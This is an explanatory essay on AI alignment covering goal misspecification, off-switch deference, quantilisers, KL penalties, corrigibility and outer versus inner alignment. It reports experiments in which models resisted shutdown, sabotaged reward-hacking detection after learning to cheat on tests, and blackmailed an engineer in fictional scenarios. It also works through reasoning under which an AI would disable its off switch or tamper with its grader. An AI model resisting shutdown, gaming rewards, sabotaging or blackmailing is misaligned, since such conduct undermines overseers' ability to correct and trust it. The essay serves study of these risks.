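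*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) comes closer to the concrete description Grace wanted. In its main example, an agent can stay at a means or move on to the end it serves. The proxy rewards the end heavily, but by mistake it also gives the means a twentieth of that reward. If the agent goes for the end, it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stays at the means forever. Similarly, a person with unlimited patience who slightly enjoyed saving money for its own sake might never spend any. The mistake is small and easy to imagine in human feedback, since people often praise useful steps. It becomes severe only when the agent can collect the small reward forever and the large one is rarely available.

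These replies establish that some small errors are disastrous under strong optimisation, but others evidently are not, and no one has shown which kind training tends to leave behind. Grace also notes that only goals about the distant future give a system much reason to transform the world, and that a system trying to win a timed chess game, for example, should not spend the time accumulating resources.

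### When the optimiser is a person using AI

Grace's comparison between AI and human values also has implications for people who control powerful AI. If an AI system with slightly different values is dangerous because it is so powerful, a person with the same power and slightly different values may be dangerous too. Some people therefore treat the person or group using AI as the optimiser. The objective is then whatever they tell the AI to pursue, and it counts as wrong to the extent that it differs from what everyone else affected would want. A group that uses AI to seize control of a country pushes the world hard towards a future few others would choose, even if the AI does exactly as it is told. This account covers misuse as well as misalignment. It also suggests that good intentions offer limited protection, because even a well-meaning ruler's plans leave things out.

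Limits on optimising power reduce the danger whether the wrong goal belongs to the AI or to its user, but a more accurate objective helps only if the user's aims are acceptable. It is also a stretch to call the seizure of the country misspecification, since the people who carry it out may have specified exactly what they want. Their aims conflict with everyone else's, and stating those aims more precisely would not resolve the conflict.

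## Remedies that correct the goal or limit the optimiser

If catastrophe requires both a misspecified objective and strong optimisation, correcting the objective or limiting the optimisation prevents it. This gives four kinds of remedy. Developers can improve the goal by having the system learn it from people and stay unsure that it has learned it correctly. They can make the system optimise less hard. They can build systems without long-range goals. Or they can make systems accept correction and shutdown, so that people can stop a strong optimiser if its goal turns out to be wrong. Each of these remedies makes AI less useful, some much more than others.

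### Learning the goal from people

Designers once expected to write down an AI system's objective. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls that this failed because nobody could state exactly when a self-driving car may cross a double line, or foresee that a robot told to clean up a room would find a house of cards it needed to leave standing. Researchers therefore turned to learning the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, which makes the reward model the proxy objective.

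But people can only rate what they see. Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, imagines asking an AI system for a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks into the booking software and puts the user's name over someone else's. The user sees a reservation and gives it a thumbs up, which rewards the hacking. Dragan also cites an experiment on tasks where the researchers knew the true objective. After training on human feedback, the system got higher ratings from human evaluators but did worse on the true objective, apparently because its mistakes had become harder to spot.

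Around 2015, Dragan worried that a robot would not understand that people care about a house of cards. By 2024, Google's Gemini model could explain this. But developers still trained systems to satisfy a reward model, so a system's knowledge of what people want did not automatically become its goal. One remedy is to ask the model what people want and use the answer as the objective. Dragan finds this promising but showed that the answers were unstable. One model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if improving their lives was too costly. It refused when it had to explain its answer and agreed when it could only say yes or no. Newer models may well be more consistent, but they would have to be very consistent, because a strong optimiser would tend to find any cases the model still judged wrongly.

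A better understanding of people can make a wrong goal more dangerous. A system that knows people would object to its goal has a reason to hide what it is doing, while one that mistakenly thinks people share its goal will pursue it openly, giving people plenty of chances to correct it.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer should keep updating the objective while the agent works, instead of fixing it in advance as their theorem assumes. If the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the designer can respond to the agent's actions, the designer doesn't have to foresee every outcome. They leave open whether this would be enough to avert catastrophe. The proposal assumes that people have settled values for the agent to learn, and that the agent has some reason to wait for an answer.

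### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed how uncertainty could supply that reason. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is U. The person can judge U but the robot cannot observe it. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, and it has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U.
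- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to the plan being worth 10 and a 30% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A person who always judges correctly will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting for that person's decision is worth an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Leaving its off switch alone therefore raises the robot's expected value by 6.

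Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about U. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

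Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with the same probability whether the plan is good or bad. How many mistakes the robot should tolerate then depends on how confident it is:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
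| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure should ignore anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for when the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is σ² × s − |μ| × c, where s is how steeply, on average, the person's chance of allowing a plan rises with its value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The gain therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as its estimate of U moves away from zero in either direction.

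Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) mentions stock trading in milliseconds, which is too fast for people to process the data. If a robot is 99% sure it is right and that confidence is accurate, overruling an error-prone person serves that person's interests. But a robot that is 99% sure and wrong will disable its off switch by the same reasoning. So the remedy replaces the problem of giving the system the right goal with the problem of giving it the right amount of doubt. That is probably easier, but the wrong amount of doubt would be just as hard to notice in ordinary use as the wrong goal.

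Developers cannot avoid this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it then could not choose a useful plan to propose. In the calculations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person benefited most when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Extra doubt made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

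### Choosing at random from the better actions

Another approach accepts that the goal will be wrong and limits how hard the system pursues it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantiliser, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. As an example of what can go wrong without one, Taylor describes a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does so even if that causes a crash.

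A quantiliser needs a base distribution that gives each possible action a probability, such as how often a competent person would take it. It ranks the actions by the proxy objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

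Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The actions in the top fraction have a combined base probability of q, so to make their probabilities add up to one the quantiliser divides each by q. Every other action gets zero. (An action on the borderline gets only part of its share.) Hence Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be a cost, never negative, that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

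expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions. One is disastrous but has the highest proxy score, and the usefulness of the other 999 is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and matches their scores. A maximiser always picks the disaster. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring actions, so it picks the disaster once in 100 times and otherwise gets an average usefulness of about 95. Imitating the person would cause the disaster once in 1,000 times and otherwise give an average usefulness of 50. The quantiliser is therefore ten times as likely as the person to cause the disaster, which is the most the bound allows, and its other actions are nearly twice as useful on average.

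The bound does not guarantee that the result is safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but raises the questions of how to estimate the expected cost and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Repetition makes both questions harder. Over 100 independent decisions, the quantiliser in the example has a 63% chance of causing the disaster at least once, compared with 10% for the person. The problem is worse when harm takes several steps, because if each of three choices can become ten times as likely, the whole sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. A developer can prevent this by quantilising over complete plans, but then needs a base distribution for them.

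The guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares three cases. If the omitted harms are unlimited but the omitted benefits are limited, a quantiliser has the best guarantee of any strategy. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has a better one. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee, because wonderful actions that the quantiliser never takes could offset, in the person's average, terrible actions in the top fraction. The long-term effects of real-world actions may well be unlimited in both directions.

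Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. In one, the true objective was to drive a car quickly out of a valley to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right, so the maximiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning, so it leaned and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely, which the true objective penalised. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers by the true objective on all three tasks. However, a quantiliser was substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The experiments are therefore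 much clearer evidence for limiting optimisation than for choosing quantilisation over imitation.

Quantilising also takes a lot of computation. With q = 0.001, a system that generates possible answers must produce about 1,000 of them to use one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that this adds so little optimisation for the computation it uses that developers would probably do better to train a bigger model for longer. Optimising less also doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to gain power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers among the decision rules it analyses.

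### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers usually limit optimisation with a penalty. They start with a reference model, typically a language model trained to predict text, and train a copy of it to score well on the reward model, subtracting points as the copy moves away from the reference. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference. Developers may also stop training early.

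In a classic 2022 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens without enough restraint. They used a large reward model to stand in for human judgement, trained smaller proxy reward models on its ratings, and optimised language models of the GPT-3 generation against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose, peaked and fell. When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the best, the change in the stand-in's score closely followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL distance and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Larger proxy models had higher peaks. A KL penalty did not improve the stand-in's score at a given KL distance, and worked much like stopping early.

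Those curves describe average behaviour at moderate distances and don't cover rare, enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors can make optimisation harmful. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in the same year that a KL penalty may not help if the tails are heavy enough.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose all outputs are about equally valuable to people, but the chance that the reward model overrates an output by more than x points is 1/x². Then it overrates one output in a trillion by more than a million points. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average proxy score by over 10,000 points without helping anyone. Its KL distance from the reference is only 0.22, hardly more than that from picking the better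 of two reference-model answers each time. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the same change would gain about 0.07 points. The KL penalty restrains only an average, so it allows a huge increase in something very rare. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could not make this change, because it can make no output more than ten times as likely as the reference model does.

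*when to use quantilization* argues that agents maximising a mixture of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour tend to settle on a single action. If that action does very large hidden harm, nothing in the mixture limits the loss.

Kwa and colleagues also examined existing reward models and found errors consistent with the harmless kind of distribution. That is reassuring about those models, but future reward models may have different errors, especially on outputs far from anything people have rated.

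Marklund and colleagues have since proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer provides, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure together do better than the best behaviour chosen with no information, provided that some choices that look equally promising without information could turn out better than others. The theorem does not provide a way to find that level. Gao and colleagues could locate their peak because they had a stand-in for the true objective to measure against. A developer with a reliable measure of the true objective for powerful systems could train on it and would need a limit much less.

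### Systems without long-range goals

Some alignment researchers question whether a useful AI system has to pursue goals of its own. For example, two programs could play noughts and crosses identically against any opponent, even though one searches through the possible continuations for the move with the best guaranteed result (minimax) and the other looks up each position in a giant table of moves. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly once it is given the new rules, while the lookup table keeps making lines and loses to almost anyone.

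Before the rules changed, nobody could have told the programs apart by their play, so calling a system goal-directed is a prediction about how it will behave in new situations. The argument that an AI system will prevent people from switching it off is a prediction of this kind. It therefore applies to systems like the minimax program and not to systems like the table. Assuming that intelligence means pursuing a goal takes for granted the part of the argument that most needs defending. The researchers who make this point generally accept that a powerful system with a slightly wrong long-term goal would be dangerous, but they think the point allows remedies other than giving such a system the right goal.

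Three kinds of design are meant to use that freedom. An approval-directed system chooses one action at a time, taking whichever its overseer would rate most highly. An imitative system does what a person would do in its place. A non-agentic system answers questions, makes predictions or checks proofs, and leaves people to act on the results.

Critics object that getting approval is itself a goal, and a misspecified one. The system that overwrote a stranger's restaurant booking, for example, would have earned its user's approval. Defenders reply that a system judged on single actions has less reason to prepare for a distant future, which limits the damage, although it could still choose actions that look better than they are. A less obvious weakness of imitation is that a system trained only to imitate could learn to plan, because predicting what people will do may require working out their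 goals and planning as they would. Dragan worries that later training could direct this ability towards the wrong goal, but agrees that the largest risks arise when systems can coherently pursue goals in situations unlike those they were trained in.

Another objection is that having no dangerous goals does not make these designs safe, because human overseers are not reliably safe. People behave tolerably well in familiar circumstances, but powerful AI could quickly put them in unfamiliar ones, with new kinds of persuasion, new weapons and far more decisions than they can think through. Making AI defer to people in those conditions would require solving many of the same problems about values as building a safe goal-directed system. Deference may also let the companies that build AI blame their customers for the results. This objection seems right, but it does not make a goal-directed system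 any safer by comparison. A mistaken person with a good adviser can still change course, and the adviser will not fight to stop them.

The larger difficulty is commercial. By late 2026, companies were using AI agents for software jobs that would take an expert a whole day. If such a job takes 500 steps and a person needs a minute to approve each one, approval alone takes more than eight hours, so the agent saves no time. Approving only the important steps would save most of that time, but then the system has to carry out the steps in between without approval, and somebody has to decide which steps are important. Non-agentic designs remain competitive where people want an answer, such as a diagnosis or a proof. For work that customers want done without their involvement, developers who refuse to build agents will mostly lose business to those who build them.

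### Systems that accept shutdown

If companies are going to build agents anyway, people need to be able to stop those agents. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described corrigible agents, which tolerate or assist attempts to change them or turn them off, do not deceive their programmers, and help keep safety measures working. The shutdown problem is the narrower problem of how to build an agent that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent the request, but otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition the problem would be trivial, because an agent that did nothing would not resist shutdown.

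The usual reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown is that it can achieve almost any goal better while it is running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this reason is weaker than people suppose. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and these can outweigh its reasons to keep running. For shutdown resistance to pose an existential risk, agents must also resist when continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals they might have.

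Thorstad makes a similar reply to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its off button stays unpressed will act to keep the button unpressed. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also care about the request for its own sake.

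This reply depends on the agent's goals. An agent that cares about people's wishes will treat a request to shut down as a reason to stop, but one that wants only to maximise some wrong objective will treat it as an obstacle. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders of the shutdown problem could say this, and asks them to argue that agents would be indifferent to people's wishes instead of assuming it. That is a fair demand. But the dependence on goals also makes willingness to shut down a weaker backup than it looks, because it is most likely to fail in systems whose goals have gone badly wrong.

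Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar derived resistance to shutdown from the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any objective that would have produced the best behaviour in its training situations. In a new situation, each objective that favours shutdown can be matched with many equally likely ones that favour staying on, so the agent is unlikely to choose shutdown. Thorstad objects that real systems generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either. The objection refutes the assumption of equal likelihood, but it doesn't establish how well a system's attitude to ordinary requests carries over to extreme ones.

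Experiments have not settled this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

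Thorstad concludes that much of this resistance came from unclear instructions, and notes that nothing harmful depended on the outcome. Both points are sound, so the results are weak evidence of a drive for self-preservation. But the points are less reassuring about emergencies, when the person giving the order may not have time to word it clearly.

Thorstad also argues that some solutions sacrifice too much usefulness. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they would have no reason to prolong their own operation. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or ten in a long one, and can press a button to choose the long run. An ordinary agent presses it and gets ten coins, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5. Both score perfectly on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness,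 which compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. If the long run offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would give up almost 500 of them on average. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

Thorstad's example shows that the loss can be large, but not that it usually would be. If people decide how long an agent runs, they may lose very little from the agent's indifference to how long that is. The loss is greatest for agents that have to keep themselves running unattended, such as a probe that must find its own power, and those are also the agents that people would find hardest to switch off.

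### What each family gives up

The hospital booking agent shows how differently these costs fall:

| Solution family | What the health ministry could do | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the goal | Learn from the judgements of patients and doctors, and have the agent ask when unsure | Staff time, and speed while the agent waits for answers |
| Optimise less | Have the agent pick at random from the best tenth of the schedules that booking clerks would draw up | Any schedule better than a clerk would think of |
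| Avoid long-range goals | Have the agent suggest one appointment at a time for a clerk to confirm | Most of the labour saving, and planning months ahead |
| Accept shutdown | Let a manager halt the agent at any moment | Work lost to mistaken halts, and possibly the agent's ability to keep itself running |

Improving the goal reduces usefulness the least and often increases it, since a booking agent that understands what patients need is a better product. Companies therefore have reason to fund much of this work whether or not they fear a catastrophe. An off switch barely reduces usefulness as long as nobody presses it by mistake. Limits on optimisation reduce usefulness more as the agent becomes more capable. Restricting an agent to schedules no better than a good clerk's loses little if the agent is barely better than a clerk, but a great deal if it could double the number of patients treated.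 The pressure to relax such a limit is thus greatest for the most capable systems, where a mistake in the goal would do the most damage.

A developer who already relies on learned goals and an off switch also has reason to limit optimisation, because the limit is less likely to fail when they do. Whether a system asks when it is unsure and stops when told depends on its goal being, at least roughly, to do what people want. A quantiliser's bound, by contrast, holds however wrong the proxy is, provided that the base distribution is safe enough and the effects the proxy leaves out are never beneficial.

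## Where a wrong goal comes from

A developer who wants to correct an AI system's goal has to know how the goal went wrong. Researchers have divided the possible causes in several ways, and each division implies a different focus for research.

### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, divides alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means that the proxy objective matches what the designers intend. Inner alignment means that the goal a system acquires in training matches the proxy objective. The acquired goal can differ from the proxy objective because many goals can produce the same high score on the training tasks.

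A simulated robot hand is a simple example of an outer failure. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained it to grasp an object by having people compare short videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it had a grip. People rated these attempts highly, so the hand was doing what its training rewarded, and the fault lay in the rewards.

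Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated an inner failure in 2022. They trained an agent to play a platform game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The reward matched what the designers wanted, but the agent had learned to run to the right.

One way to tell outer and inner failures apart is to check whether the bad behaviour would score well on the proxy objective. When the hospital agent removes patients who face long waits, the average wait falls. This improves the agent's score on the ministry's measure, so the failure is outer. Suppose the agent had instead learned to keep the list short, and removed patients whom a doctor could have seen the next day. The average wait would rise, so the failure would be inner. The test is less clear for systems that learn from human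 ratings. Nobody rated what the system did after deployment, so the answer depends on a guess about what the raters would have thought, and on whether they would have known all the facts.

Outer failures call for better objectives and better oversight. Researchers work on reward models and on ways for people to judge work they could not check alone, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Inner failures call for research on how behaviour learned in training generalises to new situations, and for methods of inspecting a system's internal workings. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list much the same pair as sources of misalignment, under the names specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation.

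### Trying to help and being able to help

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano prefers to separate what a system is trying to do from how well it does it. He calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. If it tries and fails, he considers that a problem of competence.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, contrasted Christiano's division with the split between defining good behaviour and obtaining it, which had guided much of the earlier theoretical work. He thought Christiano's version isolated the urgent part. A system that is trying to help will make mistakes, but they seem much less likely to cause human extinction, although it could still do something disastrous like building an unsafe successor. A slightly wrong definition can be ruinous under strong optimisation because of Goodhart's law. Shah also pointed out that people are often well motivated.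 He could easily imagine someone sincerely trying to help him, but not someone who could work out the ideal behaviour for achieving his goals, let alone carry it out. A system that is trying to help can also ask questions along the way, which is hard to fit into an approach that starts with a definition.

The two main splits classify the hospital's possible failures differently:

| What happened | Outer and inner alignment | Trying and competence |
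|---|---|---|
| The measure rewarded removing difficult patients, and the agent learned to improve the measure | Outer failure | The agent was not trying to do what the ministry wanted |
| The measure was sound, but the agent learned to keep the list short | Inner failure | The agent was not trying to do what the ministry wanted |
| The agent learned to get people treated soon, but misread referral letters | No failure | Competence failure |
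| The measure was flawed, but the agent learned to get people treated soon anyway | Outer and inner failure | No failure |

Christiano's split has drawbacks, some of which Shah listed himself. It is informal, whereas the older approach could draw on the mathematics of expected utility. Many researchers also expect any sufficiently intelligent system to behave like a maximiser anyway, though Shah did not find their argument compelling.

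A critic objected that the split moves some crucial problems out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they sound less pressing. These include helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Christiano agreed that a definition should not settle priorities, and said it was not obvious that alignment in his sense mattered more than these problems. He still wanted to discuss alignment separately from them, because they probably call for different skills and techniques. That is a good reason to keep the split, but it doesn't support the idea that a well-motivated system is most of what people need.

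### The case against a cheat-proof objective

An agent that ignores a flawed measure and gets people treated quickly would fail both the outer and the inner test, yet it is the agent the ministry wanted. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that developers should aim for systems like this. He criticises a plan that Christiano once described in an interview, which was to develop an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that has adopted that objective and optimises for nothing else. Turner thinks each step adds a difficulty that developers could avoid.

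Suppose a developer wants an AI system to make diamonds. The developer builds a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and trains the system to find the plans with the highest grades. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the system cares about high grades rather than diamonds, and will make diamonds only if there is no easier way to get the grade. So it has a reason to search for plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any objective of this kind, because the number of possible plans is enormous and real tasks have no precise definition. The developer then needs a grader that a superintelligence cannot trick, but only because the design gave the system a reason to trick it. Researchers have not found a safe objective of this kind even for duplicating a strawberry and then doing nothing else, which Turner takes as a sign that the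 problem lies more in the method than in the complexity of human values.

He adds that a perfect grader is impossible if the system's goal is to raise the number a physical machine outputs, since it can always do that by altering the machine. Penalties for tampering do not help for long. If honest work earns 10 points a day, and tampering loses 1,000 points once but earns 100 points a day from then on, a patient system comes out ahead by tampering after 12 days.

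Turner's alternative starts from how a training signal changes a network. Each reward or penalty slightly strengthens or weakens the computations that led to the action. He compares the signal to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* (Turner, 2023) uses dog training to show that a reward need not be a record of what is good. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws slightly. The trainer does not value slightly lifted paws, but rewarding them builds the behaviour the trainer wants.

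If this is right, a developer can worry less about how to score the plans of a superintelligent system, which could probably block or control its own training by then, and more about what early training builds in. Accurate penalties can also do harm. Turner imagines a system that cares about people and is tricked during a test into believing that someone outside the laboratory will die unless it leaves without permission. It leaves, and the developers penalise it. They wanted to teach it to respect its limits, but they may have weakened its concern for people in danger.

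Turner's other main argument is that people have brain circuits that reward things such as sugar, but do not simply pursue the activity of those circuits or whatever triggers it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that past rewards helped to form, not maximising reward. In the terms of the split, human values are therefore an inner alignment failure, and a developer who insists on inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced them. Turner estimates that this evidence is worth about one bit, enough to double the odds of a hypothesis.

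One of Turner's own examples complicates his argument. He cites a 1986 medical report about a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve pain. She found the stimulation intensely pleasurable, spent whole days pressing the button and lost interest in her husband and children. Turner uses the case to show that optimising human reward circuits would be terrible, so it is lucky that people usually don't. But the case also shows that people can lose values built by reward once they control the reward directly, and an AI system might gain such control much more easily than a person can.

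Turner also denies that a system needs a single perfect goal. He expects AI systems to have many values, as people do, and thinks people could survive if the system cared about them strongly enough. A system that cared about both people and paperclips would look for plans that served both. The outcome for people would still depend on how the system weighed its values against each other, as with the restaurant agent and its dissatisfied customers.

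### What defenders of the split reply

Some of the disagreement disappears once people state the plan more carefully. Christiano told Turner that the objective need only track human wishes in the situations the system can bring about, closely enough that the system cannot predict where the two differ. Hubinger has called it a mistake to have based the original terms on the assumption that the one right way to build an aligned system is to find an aligned objective and then a model that optimises it.

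In a weaker version that Hubinger described to Turner, the reward function only has to describe a goal worth having. Suppose a person behind one-way glass watches a robot solve mazes and presses a button whenever it reaches a gold coin. A clever robot could fool the person with a fake display, but that doesn't matter if training has produced a robot whose goal is gold coins. Turner mostly accepted this. Hubinger's side of the exchange, which Turner wrote and Hubinger approved, adds that developers would probably need many more rewards to rule out a robot whose goal is any metal disc, and to discourage deception. The hand that hovered in front of the camera, for example, fooled its raters during ordinary training, though it was far from superintelligent. Turner disagreed about what to learn from the hand but did not pursue the point.

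Daniel Ziegler, another researcher who keeps a version of the split, wants a guarantee that people can evaluate every training situation the system can understand, and another that the system will avoid catastrophic decisions in every situation it could meet in use. Turner thinks both demand too much, since probably no human who ever lived would behave acceptably in every possible situation. He would settle for a system that starts out well disposed and wants to stay that way. That standard is reasonable for a person, whom other people can restrain, but it is less obviously enough for a system that nobody could restrain if it changed.

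Others defend the split because developers can choose a reward function but cannot directly choose a system's values. One reader accepted nearly all of Turner's account of training but drew the opposite conclusion. This reader argued that if the signal shapes a system without determining what it wants, developers have even less control over the result, which is likely to be a strange set of values that nobody could have predicted from the training process. Turner would agree that predicting what a given signal produces is the central unsolved problem. He does not expect a precise theory in time, but he thinks researchers can make progress without one.

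Turner seems right that outer and inner alignment are not both necessary. If so, the fact that a superintelligence could cheat a training method's objective is not enough reason to dismiss the method. The distinction is still useful for working out where a particular failure began. Turner's optimism is harder to assess by argument, because it depends on whether developers can learn which kinds of training produce good values that carry over to new situations.

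### When reward hacking spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on the effects of training with a flawed reward. They took a pretrained model, gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it in real coding environments where it could cheat. One trick was to make a program exit early in a way that the tests counted as success. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave badly in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although its training had never rewarded sabotage. Ordinary safety training in chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

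In a remedy called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern. Misalignment rose clearly as models learned to hack rewards, and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. But models that learned to hack with an inoculating prompt scored about as well as those that never learned.

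The distinction between outer and inner alignment explains how this failure began. The coding environments rewarded cheating, which is an outer failure, and closing the loopholes prevents both the cheating and its spread. But the distinction does not explain the effect of inoculation very well. The objective was equally flawed with and without the prompt, and the model learned to exploit it either way, yet the model became much worse without the prompt. Turner's view fits this result better because it focuses on what each reward strengthens. Rewarding a model for cheating that it believes is forbidden may strengthen a general willingness to act against people's wishes. If the model has permission to cheat, the same reward may strengthen only a habit of using permitted shortcuts. Christiano's split also describes the difference, since a model that cheats with permission can still be trying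 to do what its developers want.

*Shallow Beliefs* then tested whether developers could get the same protection without the prompt, by training a model on synthetic documents (texts written by other models) to believe that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The misalignment still spread, even though the model expressed the belief far more often after training, kept it under hostile questioning and in debate, and described its own reward hacking more favourably. A developer who relied on asking the model what it believed would have expected the remedy to work.

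A good test score after a remedy may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment, so that it reappears only when the context contains certain triggers. A developer therefore has to test a model in many contexts before concluding that a remedy has changed its goal.

### Teaching reasons instead of answers

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, models working as agents sometimes used unethical means to achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, whether the conduct had spread from training in other skills, or whether safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely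 responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat conversations, so a model acting alone in a dramatic story behaved the way it had learned in pretraining that AI characters behave. Models misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They counted the training data in tokens, each usually a word or part of one.

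| Added training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with reasons, on a larger scale | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

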